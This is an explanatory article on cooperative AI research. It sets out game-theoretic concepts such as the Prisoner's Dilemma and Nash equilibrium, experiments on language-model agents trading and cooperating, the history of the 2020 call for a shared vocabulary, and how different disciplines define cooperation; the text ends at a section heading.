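# A unified theory and shared vocabulary for cooperation among AI agents

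## What would a theory of cooperation among AI agents have to describe?

An AI agent is a software system that takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Many agents now buy, book, schedule and write code for people, and in doing so they meet other people's agents. Research on cooperation among AI agents studies when these systems reach outcomes that suit everyone they act for, and why they often fail to. It draws on machine learning and on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists, biologists and psychologists have studied cooperation for much longer, each in their own terms. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues called for a "unified theory and vocabulary" to connect this work. They meant a vocabulary for researchers, which is separate from the signalling codes that agents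 sometimes invent when they train together.

### A sale between two assistants

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a small real case in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees to trade second-hand goods. Claude interviewed each of them for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what price. Their answers went into a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before it starts work. Each person's Claude agent then posted listings and haggled in ordinary English on the company's chat platform, and no human approved the deals. The agents closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

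One of the goods was a broken folding bike. Anthropic ran the market four times with different models acting for the participants, and in more than one run an agent for the same buyer bought the bike from an agent for the same seller. The bike sold for $65 when the larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, acted for the seller and for $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

The buyer and the seller are the *principals*, the people on whose behalf the agents act. Economists already use the words "principal" and "agent" for AI. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) define AI agents as autonomous software that pursues goals "on behalf of human principals". A *game* is a model of an encounter like this one. It lists the players, the options open to each, and the *payoff* (a number for how good the result is) that each player gets from every combination of choices. Suppose the seller would sell the bike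 for anything above $30 and the buyer values it at $80. A sale at $65 gives the seller a payoff of 35 and the buyer 15. At $38 the payoffs are 8 and 42. If the talks fail, both get 0.

Either sale is a *Pareto improvement* on no sale, meaning a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Raising the price from $38 to $65 is not a Pareto improvement, because the buyer pays the seller's extra $27. *Social welfare* is a single measure of how well the whole group does, such as the total or average payoff. The total here is 50 at either price, so a researcher who looks only at the total will see no difference between the two sales, though the price matters to the seller. Dafoe and colleagues call looking at the group's welfare the planner perspective and looking at one party's own payoff the individual perspective. In Project Deal, the individuals mostly did not notice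 what they had lost. They gave Opus's deals an average fairness rating of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4, the midpoint, meant fair to both sides.

In a simpler version of the haggling, each agent writes down one price, and the bike changes hands at the seller's price if the buyer's is at least as high. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. If both agents write $65, they are in equilibrium, because a higher demand or a lower offer would lose the sale, and a lower demand or a higher offer would gain nothing. The same is true if both write $38, or any other price between $30 and $80. There can also be an equilibrium with no sale. If the seller's agent writes $90 and the buyer's writes $20, neither can make the sale happen by changing its own price except at a loss to its principal. So an equilibrium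 is stable but may still be bad for everyone, as in this case, where both principals would have gained from a sale at $65.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the sale, good equilibria exist and the agents only have to settle on the same one. The Prisoner's Dilemma is harder because its only equilibrium is bad. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, the familiar story about prison sentences came from Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford.

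A swap of books has the same structure. Two agents have agreed that their principals will exchange books by post, and they will never deal with each other again. Each decides whether to send its principal's book (to *cooperate*) or to keep it (to *defect*). Giving up a book costs its owner 0.5, and receiving the other one is worth 1.5. The resulting payoffs are the ones that Dafoe and colleagues use for the game, with the first agent's payoff written first:

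| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **First agent defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If the second agent sends its book, the first gets 1 by sending its own and 1.5 by keeping it. If the second keeps its book, the first gets −0.5 by sending and 0 by keeping. Keeping is better by 0.5 in both cases, and the same is true for the second agent. So mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, and neither is an outcome where only one agent sends its book, because an agent that sends its book could gain 0.5 by keeping it. That leaves mutual defection, which is an equilibrium because an agent that switched to sending alone would lose 0.5. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would raise both agents' payoffs, and therefore the average, from 0 to 1. This is a Pareto improvement, but neither agent can bring it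 about alone.

A change in the game can help players who care only about their own payoffs, but more intelligence cannot, because the reasoning above is already correct. One such change is to allow binding promises. If the first agent can commit itself to sending its book if and only if the second does, the second does best to send. Another is repetition. Suppose the agents swap repeatedly and both play "tit for tat", which means cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. An agent that keeps its book once gains 0.5 today but loses 1.5 next time, when its partner keeps a book in return. If the chance of a next time is *p*, keeping the book is worthwhile only when 1.5 × *p* is less than 0.5, or *p* is below one third. Above that, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, although mutual defection remains one too.

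### Where the agents' choices come from

Game theorists usually assume that the players know the game. Agents in *multi-agent reinforcement learning* typically start without that knowledge and train together in a shared environment, by trial, error and reward. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) has a running example in which three simulated robots collect apples on a grid. Each robot has a skill level and each apple has a level too. Robots can collect an apple only if they stand beside it and their levels add up to at least the apple's. At every step, each robot observes the grid and picks one of six actions, such as moving left or trying to collect. Their combined actions change the grid, and each robot receives a number, its reward, which might be +1 whenever any robot collects an apple. An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions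 from what it observes. Policies start out random, and over many runs a learning algorithm shifts each one towards the actions that bring in the most reward over time. The agents usually do not know each other's reward functions, or even their own, and learn only from the rewards they receive.

This is harder than training one agent because the others are learning too. A lone learner faces an environment with fixed rules. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that with several learners, each agent's environment includes the changing policies of the rest, so its expected return can shift while its own policy stays the same, and the standard guarantees that learning will converge no longer apply. The choice of reward also affects whether agents learn to cooperate. In the one-off book swap, keeping the book gives an agent 0.5 more whatever its partner does,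 so agents that learn from their own payoffs tend towards mutual defection. If a trainer instead rewarded each agent with the total of both payoffs, sending a book would add 1 to each agent's reward, and the dilemma would vanish. That works for a warehouse where one owner runs all the robots, but two people who each want their own agent to look after them may not agree to it.

An agent built on a language model already has habits when it starts a game. Its developer has trained the model on a great deal of text, then trained it further to follow instructions and behave in certain ways. The agent is given its goal in words and usually receives no reward from the play itself. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 standard games from text descriptions. In the same ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-5 Nano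 cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. People cooperate about 37% of the time on average in one-shot versions.

When both players know that the game ends after round ten, neither can lose future cooperation by defecting in that round. If both will defect in round ten anyway, neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. This argument, called backward induction, predicts defection in every round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. These models are no longer the newest, and Affonso's figures offer little help in predicting how their successors play. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini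 3 Flash.

Some models also fail to cooperate more when they play the same partner repeatedly. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated more when they kept the same partner (56.1% of decisions) than when partners changed (28.5%), as one would expect from the argument about tit for tat. The model Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions. Another model, Phi, cooperated less with a fixed partner (28%) than with changing ones (50%).

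The payoff table for the book swap is exact, but a real agent may know much less about its principal's preferences. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where agents traded real books for employees, each agent had only a five-minute chat from which to learn its person's tastes. Its ranking of ten books then agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people, and much less because of how they traded. Instructions also had a limited effect. In Project Deal, Anthropic found no statistically significant gain from telling an agent to bargain hard, but a seller represented by Opus instead of Haiku earned $2.68 more on average for the same item.

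Such agents can also fail for reasons other than temptation. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave between 4 and 16 simulated researchers an agent each and had the agents share an overnight computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. It scored each group by the value of its finished work, as a percentage of the best possible value. One Claude Opus 5 agent that served all the researchers reached 64%. Separate Opus 5 agents reached 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not. In bigger teams, many agents did nothing at all. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

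Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank the work by value. Teams of four and eight now did better than the single agent, even when the lead could only give advice. Such advice would not help two self-interested players in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, because each would still gain just as much by defecting. The teams seem to have lacked someone to set priorities, so a theory built around the Prisoner's Dilemma alone would misdiagnose their problem.

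### What a vocabulary does and what a theory does

A shared vocabulary lets people in two fields see that they are studying the same thing. Albrecht and colleagues, whose textbook lies between reinforcement learning and game theory, include a short dictionary for the purpose:

| Reinforcement learning | Game theory |
|---|---|
| environment | game |
| agent | player |
| reward | payoff or utility |
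| policy | strategy |

With these equivalents, a programmer who has trained two policies until neither can improve alone can recognise the result as a Nash equilibrium and look up what game theorists have proved about when equilibria exist and how many a game may have. These equivalents are not all exact. Game theorists sometimes use "strategy" for a single action, which a policy is not. The meaning of "cooperative" varies even more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates acts against its own immediate interest. In the textbook, agents in a "fully cooperative" setting all share a goal, so this conflict does not arise. Other disciplines define the word differently again.

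A theory lets us derive conclusions from assumptions. If each agent in the book swap maximises its own payoff, both defect. If they have a one-in-two chance of meeting again, the same assumption allows lasting cooperation. Such conclusions can be false even when the vocabulary fits. Affonso's models were players with strategies and payoffs, but many of them still cooperated in a last round, where maximising their own payoffs would have led them all to defect. To predict what they would do, a theory would need to describe not only the payoffs but also the dispositions that training has left in each model and how much each agent knows about what its principal wants.

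## Why did AI researchers ask for a common vocabulary?

Seven of the eight people who wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory: Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel. The eighth, Allan Dafoe, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They wrote a first draft in August 2019 and finished the paper in December 2020 for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The workshop's statement of aims, published in September 2020, listed fields that should take part, from game theory to cryptography, but did not mention a common vocabulary.

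In the December paper, Dafoe and colleagues wrote that researchers lacked a common aim to direct scattered projects at one large problem, and a unified theory and vocabulary for carrying insights from one project to another. They also wrote that too few people were deliberately setting up conversations between communities, including those outside AI.

Dafoe and colleagues proposed a common aim of solving *cooperation problems*, situations in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Their examples ranged from self-driving cars to pandemics. One car might make room for another to cross several lanes, but only if the other could commit to moving on rather than staying in the gap. A government might agree to share medical supplies but face great pressure to break the agreement in a crisis. Both cases require promises that others can rely on. If problems so different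 in scale share a structure, a solution to one may help with the other, but researchers need common terms to notice the similarity.

### Would insights pass between fields?

Biologists ask how single cells came to form bodies, economists ask when people reach arrangements that benefit them, and political scientists ask why states fight costly wars. Dafoe and colleagues expect AI and these fields to share results more easily once AI researchers present their work as part of the same inquiry. They mention one case where this had already happened, in which researchers planned routes for several robots by treating the routes as goods in an auction, so that the robots "bought" paths that avoided collisions.

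Sarit Kraus had made a similar argument 23 years earlier, with more cases. She worked in distributed AI, the forerunner of today's research on multi-agent systems. Kraus (1997), in *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments*, urged her colleagues to borrow from other fields that study how many individuals interact. She and her collaborators had tried this several times:

| Borrowed from | Problem | How they matched the two | What they had to add or change |
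|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory | Data servers decide which of them will store new files | Servers are players, and an allocation of files is an agreement | Payoffs for the servers, and a quick way to compute strategies |
| Physics | Hundreds of couriers collect packages across a city | Couriers are moving particles, packages are fixed ones, and a collection is a collision | The rules for collisions |
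| Operations research | Trucks, cranes and boats form groups to do transport jobs | Forming groups is like dividing a set into parts at the lowest cost | A method that the agents can run without a central computer |
| Negotiation handbooks | A program plays the board game Diplomacy against people | The program thinks up options in one module and bargains in another, as a handbook advises | Exact procedures in place of informal advice |

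The server example shows how much work such borrowing takes. Each server wanted files placed where they would earn it the most, and no central authority could settle disputes. Kraus adapted a bargaining model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which players take turns making offers and lose by delaying. A server could accept an offer, reject it or walk out. Rubinstein's model supplied definitions of players, agreements and strategies. But game theorists usually take payoffs as given, so Kraus had to work out what a file was worth to a server from the costs of storage, retrieval and distance. Some of her assumptions also differed from those usual in game theory, so she had to find the equilibria again. Under her model, the servers reached efficient agreements without delay, with better results than the fixed allocation rule then in use.

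Kraus concluded from these projects that the effort of borrowing from another field depends on how closely the individuals it studies resemble software agents and on how formal its theories are. Particles are very unlike agents, but once she had matched the two, she only had to adjust the equations. People are much more like agents, but a social scientist's informal advice is hard to turn into an algorithm.

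Kraus's cases support the claim that insights can pass between fields, but they also show that a common vocabulary isn't necessary if someone does the translating. Shared terms would have saved her some of the matching, such as deciding that a server is a player, but she would still have needed the payoffs and a faster algorithm. She did not ask for a single theory either, and chose among theories according to five features of the problem: whether the agents share a goal, whether their designers can agree on rules, how many agents there are, whether people are among them, and how many resources communication and computation use. She would use game theory for a company's agent that trades with another company's agent, but would look to the negotiation handbooks for one that sells to a person, because a person will not follow a fixed protocol.

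Shortly before Dafoe and colleagues finished their paper, five computer scientists also called for joint work. Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2020) wrote *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation* for the Computing Community Consortium, which publishes papers on research priorities for policymakers and the public. They recommended a US federal research programme that would bring in psychologists, linguists, lawyers and philosophers, and observed that cooperation "can mean many different things". In early distributed AI it meant agents sharing one goal, while in economics it can arise between selfish agents who meet repeatedly.

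Bertino and colleagues also gave an example that is hard to describe in either way. A person eats a candy bar today and thinks they should go to the gym tomorrow. An assistant that learns from what the person does will keep supplying candy. A payoff table cannot show whether the assistant is cooperating with the person, because someone must first decide which of the person's preferences the payoffs should represent.

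### The "amorphous cloud of meaning"

Dafoe and colleagues wanted the term "Cooperative AI" to have a precise scope. They warned that it might otherwise acquire an "amorphous cloud of meaning" and blur into aligned AI, trustworthy AI and beneficial AI. They defined it as AI research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare.

Cooperative AI is hardest to separate from *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system want what its principal intends. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem, because the principal's wishes take priority over the agent's. Cooperative AI takes the agents' preferences as given and mainly concerns "horizontal" problems, in which several principals' wishes all count. In Anthropic's market for second-hand goods, an agent that misunderstood what its seller wanted would have a vertical problem. If two agents understood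 their principals perfectly and still failed to agree on a price, the problem would be horizontal.

The term began to spread almost at once. In notes on the paper *Cooperative AI* (2021), written in March 2021, a reader welcomed the new name because it brought multi-agent learning, value alignment, safety, human preferences and social good "under one umbrella". That list includes alignment, which Dafoe and colleagues had placed largely outside the field.

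People who joined the field later also had trouble defining it. An employee of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds this research, wrote a post called *Cooperative AI* about what had confused them as a beginner. While preparing for their job interview, they had collected six descriptions of cooperative AI, all from the 2020 paper, but could not get a clear picture from them. One description covers any AI research that can help solve cooperation problems, while another covers only building agents with the abilities that cooperation needs. The employee decided that the field was too new to have an agreed definition. In a later comment, they added that it typically deals with *mixed-motive* situations, where interests partly agree and partly conflict. The 2020 paper has a broader scope, which also includes agents that share all their goals, as well as tools such as translation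 software.

Even the single sentence about joint welfare doesn't specify whether total welfare must rise or whether no party may lose. Suppose a new arrangement gives one party 10 more and the other 2 less. Total welfare rises by 8, but the change is not a Pareto improvement, because one party loses. Two researchers could accept the definition and still disagree about whether an agent that brought about this arrangement had solved a cooperation problem. Dafoe and colleagues were right that the term needed a precise scope, but their definition is not quite precise enough.

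### Why start early?

Dafoe and colleagues also argue that research on cooperation is more valuable if done early. Much cooperation depends on words, norms, protocols and institutions that people established long ago. If many AI systems go into use with poor conventions, those conventions may be hard to replace.

They give no model of this, but a small example shows how it could happen. Suppose shopping agents can write their offers in an old format or a new one. When two agents meet, each gains 1 if both use the old format, 2 if both use the new one, and 0 if their formats differ. If a share *q* of the other agents uses the new format, an agent can expect 2*q* from the new format and 1 − *q* from the old. The new one is better only if 2*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, so *q* must be above one third. Below that, no agent gains by switching alone, although all would be better off if they switched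 together.

Software may escape such a trap more easily than people do. A developer can update every copy of an agent on the same day, and if its agents make up more than a third of the market, other developers will then gain by following. Agents might also learn to read both formats. The danger is greater when there are many developers and each one's share is too small to make the others follow.

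This is a good reason to study cooperation before agents are widespread, but a weaker reason for researchers to agree on their terms, because the conventions in question are those of deployed systems and their users. A common research vocabulary would help only by making the research faster. Researchers can also get stuck with a badly chosen term, because once textbooks, courses and tests all use it, anyone who abandons it alone will be harder to understand.

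### Too many games of pure conflict

Many of the best-known successes in AI before 2020 came in games where one side wins only if the other loses, such as chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. Iyad Rahwan, then a professor at MIT, had already objected in MIT Technology Review's *AI Can Beat Us at Poker* that most human interaction is not like that, and called this "a blind spot for ambitious AI".

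Researchers had a good reason to begin with such games. In a two-player *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, each player can find a strategy that guarantees it a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. If both play such strategies, they are in a Nash equilibrium. There may be several equilibria, but the players do not need to agree on one, because a strategy from one equilibrium works just as well against a strategy from another. The agents in the folding bike sale do need to agree. If the seller's agent holds out for the $65 equilibrium and the buyer's agent holds out for the $38 one, they will lose the sale. An agent trained only on zero-sum games never faces this problem and has no opportunity to learn to cooperate.

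Dafoe and colleagues studied citations to find out how far the preference for studying conflict went. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort multi-agent papers by whether the parties' payoffs always rise together (common interest), sometimes do (mixed motive) or never do (conflicting interest). Then they compared how often different fields cited each group. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on conflicting interests, compared with 4% for other multi-agent papers and 2% for economics.

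As a share of their multi-agent citations, machine learning researchers cited work on pure conflict at least five times as often as economists did. Even so, 85–90% of machine learning's multi-agent citations went to other work. The figures show that machine learning focused on conflict more than neighbouring fields did, but not that conflict dominated it.

Dafoe and colleagues call their keywords a rough proxy, and the method could go wrong in several ways:

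- A researcher may cite a paper about chess for its learning algorithm, with no interest in conflict. This is probably commoner in machine learning than in economics, and would make the gap look larger than it is.
- Games like chess and poker have names that are easy to search for. A paper about two drivers at a junction may contain none of the keywords, although the drivers face a cooperation problem.
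- Fields use different words for the same thing. If economists write about pure conflict without mentioning any of the games on the list, the count will miss their work. A keyword study is least reliable where fields lack a common vocabulary, and that is the very problem the paper describes.

A gap this large would probably remain after correcting some mislabelling, but the exact percentages deserve little weight. Citations also measure attention rather than usefulness. Poker researchers developed counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program adjusts its play according to how much better its other options would have done. Others later used it to improve play in mixed-motive games. Dafoe and colleagues also note that by 2020 interest was growing in Hanabi, a card game in which all players win or lose together, and in mixed-motive problems such as alliances and tax policy.

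### Is it only a new name?

Researchers on multi-agent systems had studied auctions, negotiation, norms, voting and trust for decades, as Dafoe and colleagues show in their own literature review. A sceptic could therefore say that "Cooperative AI" is an umbrella term that adds little to that research.

Dafoe and colleagues expected this objection and replied that a field should not be judged by what it overlaps with. Calling biology applied chemistry, they say, tells us little about it. They see a field as a bet on which conversations will be productive, and they are betting that AI researchers will learn more about cooperation by talking to biologists and social scientists than by continuing separately. They also expect the new field to involve less work on zero-sum games than multi-agent research as a whole, and more on *social dilemmas*, in which each party gains by acting selfishly, yet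 all do better if none does. And they think a field's name should make its purpose clear, which "game theory" and "multi-agent AI" do not.

This is a reasonable answer, but they do not say what would count as losing the bet. The obvious test is whether the new field produces results that researchers would not have reached without it. Kraus's projects show that some of the exchange was happening long before the field had its name.

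### What came of the proposal

In May 2021 Dafoe, Bachrach, Larson and Graepel made their case to a wider audience in *Nature*, together with Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and AI, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they argued that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. They called for a science of cooperative AI connected to psychology, law, history, anthropology and economics. Affonso's later experiments give their argument some support, because newer language models did not reliably cooperate more than older ones, although the rate of cooperation in one game is an imperfect measure of skill at cooperating.

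Funding followed quickly. The Centre for the Governance of AI credits the paper by Dafoe and colleagues with the creation of the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation. According to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* page, the money came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures. Dafoe, Graepel, Hadfield and Horvitz became trustees.

Little of the funding has gone to defining terms. Of the twelve grants the Cooperative AI Foundation listed in December 2024, only one had a definition as its stated aim. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, received $123,682 for 2023–2025 to define intention, including the collective intention of agents that pursue a goal together. A definition of collective intention has to cover what each agent believes about the others' intentions, because two agents can want the same result without relying on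 each other to achieve it. Halpern also planned to study how agents could signal their intentions, and how they could reward or punish one another based on how reliable those signals were.

Wolfram Barfuss at the University of Bonn received €172,000 for the same years to study when learning agents come to cooperate without being designed to. The project applies ideas from complex systems research to reinforcement learning. The Foundation listed one output, the paper *Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, as forthcoming in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Formal theory received more money than definitions did. Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University received $500,000 for work on the foundations of decision theory and game theory for advanced AI agents. Most of the other grants paid for experiments, training methods, and ways to test how well agents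 cooperate.

The field has grown since then. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for 14 places, with applications up 35% on the year before. Slides for a University of Waterloo (2025) course give the 2020 definition almost word for word, along with the paper's four groups of abilities (understanding, communication, commitment and institutions). This is weak evidence that the terms have spread, because Larson, who co-wrote the paper, teaches there. Interest from outside AI is stronger evidence. In *Evolution of Cooperation and Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, biologists at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology present three publications on how cooperation emerges and remains stable, and connect them to the design and regulation of autonomous systems.

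Applications and courses show that the name has attracted people, but getting them to use words in the same way is harder. The Cooperative AI Foundation exists to improve "cooperative intelligence", which it describes as the skills needed to promote cooperation between people, machines or organisations. It says researchers have yet to fully work out what those skills are. The foundation also warns students in the *Cooperative Infrastructure* unit of its introductory course that "infrastructure" and "institutions" are more or less interchangeable there.

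## What does each discipline mean by cooperation?

Two delivery robots from rival companies meet every day in a narrow corridor. Each follows a fixed rule: when something large comes towards it, it slows down and pulls in to the wall. Pulling in costs a robot 4 seconds and saves the other one 10. Neither robot can tell the other from a laundry trolley, and the companies have never discussed the matter. These are the possible outcomes in seconds saved, with the first robot's result written first:

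| | Second robot pulls in | Second robot keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **First robot pulls in** | 6, 6 | −4, 10 |
| **First robot keeps going** | 10, −4 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same structure as the book swap, and pulling in corresponds to sending the book. An economist and a philosopher could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the robots are cooperating.

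### Why a behaviour persists

West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, tried to clear up the vocabulary that biologists use for cooperation. They start from a scheme that the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964. It sorts behaviours by their effects on the *actor*, who performs the behaviour, and the *recipient*, whom it affects. An effect is good if it increases the number of offspring that an individual has over its lifetime:

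| | Good for the recipient | Bad for the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| **Good for the actor** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Bad for the actor** | Altruism | Spite |

West and colleagues define cooperation as behaviour that benefits the recipient and that natural selection favours at least partly for that reason. All altruism and some mutually beneficial behaviour meet this definition, but by-products do not. An elephant's dung feeds dung beetles, but the elephant produces it only to get rid of waste. Two species of bacteria that happen to feed on each other's waste are not cooperating either. One of them would be cooperating if it evolved to produce more waste because a well-fed partner gives it more in return.

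A biologist applying this definition to the robots would have to ask why the companies keep the rule. If they keep it only because it stops their robots from hitting trolleys, the other robot's 10 seconds are a by-product, like the beetles' food. If each company keeps it because the other would otherwise reprogram its robots to keep going, the same movement is cooperation. This holds even if the rule began as protection against trolleys, because West and colleagues consider what maintains a behaviour as well as what first produced it.

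Biologists have often used the same word for different things. Some called any behaviour that benefits both parties "mutualism", while ecologists kept that word for cooperation between species, such as yucca plants and the moths that pollinate them. The evolution of a behaviour that benefits the actor is easy to explain, but a lasting partnership between two species is harder to explain.

The term "altruism" has caused more confusion. In 1971 Robert Trivers called taking turns at helping "reciprocal altruism". But an animal that helps today and receives more help in return tomorrow than it gave has gained over its lifetime, so in Hamilton's scheme its behaviour is mutual benefit. An agent that plays tit for tat to secure its partner's future cooperation isn't altruistic either.

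Other biologists compare the actor only with its neighbours. Suppose an animal spends 1 unit of energy to get food worth 3, which it shares equally with one neighbour. The animal gains 0.5 overall, and the neighbour gains 1.5. Wilson and colleagues call this behaviour "weakly altruistic" because the actor gains less than its neighbour. West and colleagues call it mutual benefit because the actor has more than if it had done nothing. Whether a gene spreads depends on how its carriers do compared with the whole population, and the neighbour is only a small part of that population.

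### Choosing to contribute

Experimental economists and psychologists usually define cooperation as choosing an option that helps the group at the chooser's expense, which is easier to count. In a *public goods game*, for example, each of four players has 1 unit of money and can put it into a pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. A player who puts in 1 gets back only 0.5 of it, so keeping the money always pays better. But if everyone contributes, each ends up with 2 instead of the 1 they would have if no one did.

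By this standard, the robots cooperate every time they meet, because each chooses the option that takes 4 seconds of its time and helps the other. Motives don't matter, so a participant who contributed by mistake would count as a cooperator. Affonso measures language models' cooperation rates this way. Researchers can then study motives separately. Dafoe and colleagues cite experiments in which people contributed more when they had to decide quickly, which suggests that cooperating may be most people's first impulse.

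People also contribute when they are among strangers they will never meet again, and pay to punish those who don't. The economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher call this *strong reciprocity*, a readiness to reward people who follow norms and punish those who break them. Herbert Gintis modelled its evolution in 2000 and described strong reciprocators as altruistic, because they make themselves worse off to help unrelated people. West and colleagues object that in this model and several related ones, cooperation makes the whole group, including the cooperator, more likely to survive.

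West and colleagues use a public goods game to show how much this can matter. If only one of the four players contributes, that player ends up with 0.5 and the others with 1.5 each, so the contributor has a tenth of the group's 5 units. In a group without contributors, each member has a quarter. They measure an individual's success as its share of the group's resources multiplied by the group's reproductive success. If groups without contributors reproduce less than 40% as successfully as groups with one, a quarter of their success is less than a tenth of the other group's, so the lone contributor does better than a member of a group without contributors. Its behaviour is then called altruistic if it is compared with the other three players, but mutual benefit if it is compared with the whole population.

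### "Cooperative" games and "cooperative" tasks

Game theorists and machine learning researchers often use "cooperative" to describe a situation, regardless of what the players do in it, but the two groups use it for different kinds of situations.

In game theory, a game is *cooperative* if the players can make binding agreements and non-cooperative if they cannot. In *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023) use this distinction to work out how systems of self-interested software agents could behave. Nash equilibrium is a non-cooperative concept because it depends on whether any one player could gain by changing their choice alone. The central concept in cooperative theory is the *core*, the set of outcomes from which no group of players could gain by changing their choices together. In one version of the core in the paper, an outcome is excluded only if some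 group could be sure of gaining whatever the remaining players do.

The two theories select different outcomes in the corridor. As in the book swap, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, where both robots keep going. This outcome is not in the core, because the companies could agree to have both robots pull in and save 6 seconds each. The outcome where both pull in is in the core, because the companies cannot both do better. A company that switched its robot to keep going would also get 0 if the other company did the same.

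So players can cooperate in a non-cooperative game, as two agents do when they play tit for tat without a contract. Some players can also do badly in a cooperative game, because a group may make a binding agreement at their expense.

In machine learning, a "cooperative" task is often one in which all the agents receive the same reward, as in the "fully cooperative" setting in the textbook by Albrecht and colleagues. Dafoe and colleagues point out that a 2005 survey of cooperative learning by Panait and Luke mostly covered agents whose interests coincide. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) cite Du and colleagues (2023) as a more recent example of work on agents with the same objective, but consider this assumption increasingly unrealistic for AI systems in real use. They also complain that definitions of cooperation are often informal or inconsistent,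 and refer readers to *Social semantics*.

Suppose that one delivery company buys the other and rewards both robots with the total time saved. Pulling in now adds 6 to each robot's reward (the other's 10 seconds minus its own 4), whatever the other robot does. The robots move exactly as they did before, but a machine learning researcher will now call the task cooperative. An experimental economist will no longer count pulling in as cooperation, because neither robot has any reason to keep going.

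### A panel of computer scientists

At a British workshop in 1996, researchers on multi-agent systems debated the meaning of "cooperation". *On cooperation in multi-agent systems* (Doran, Franklin and colleagues, 1997) reports the discussion, in which three of the four panellists offered different definitions.

Franklin's definition of cooperation was the broadest. He held that agents can cooperate without intending to, and he counted a group of robots that gather pucks as cooperating although none of them is trying to work with the others. Each robot drives straight ahead until it meets an obstacle, then backs off and goes in another direction. To an observer, they seem to be working together.

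Doran defined agents as cooperating if their actions help to achieve a common goal that none could reach alone, or if they pursue their own goals while also helping other agents achieve theirs. Two robots that carry a large object together meet the first condition. For the second, Doran imagined two robots building towers of different colours, where one robot passes the other a brick it needs. The goals may be implicit, so an observer can assign them to machines that have no representation of a goal. The delivery robots cooperate under this definition because each delivers its own parcels and also helps the other deliver.

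Norman's definition was the strictest. To cooperate, agents must act for a common purpose and a common benefit, and must intend to act together. In his example, a lorry on a motorway moves to the inside lane as a car comes up behind it, and the car's driver takes this for cooperation. But the lorry driver may not have seen the car and may only be getting ready to leave at the next exit. Norman concluded that watching behaviour from outside is not enough to tell whether agents are cooperating.

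He also excluded some ordinary trade. If a network designer pays a surveyor to inspect a site, both benefit, but only the designer has the goal of producing a network design. By the same reasoning, the agents that traded the folding bike in Anthropic's market were not cooperating, although both principals could gain from the sale. Norman did count two airlines that agree to sell joint routes as cooperating, even if a third airline loses customers. These cases are hard to distinguish, because the airlines are also pursuing their own profits, and the designer and surveyor also have an agreement.

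Doran and colleagues thought it unlikely that everyone would ever accept one definition of cooperation. They expected researchers to eventually define several types, which together would cover the whole range.

### Acting together

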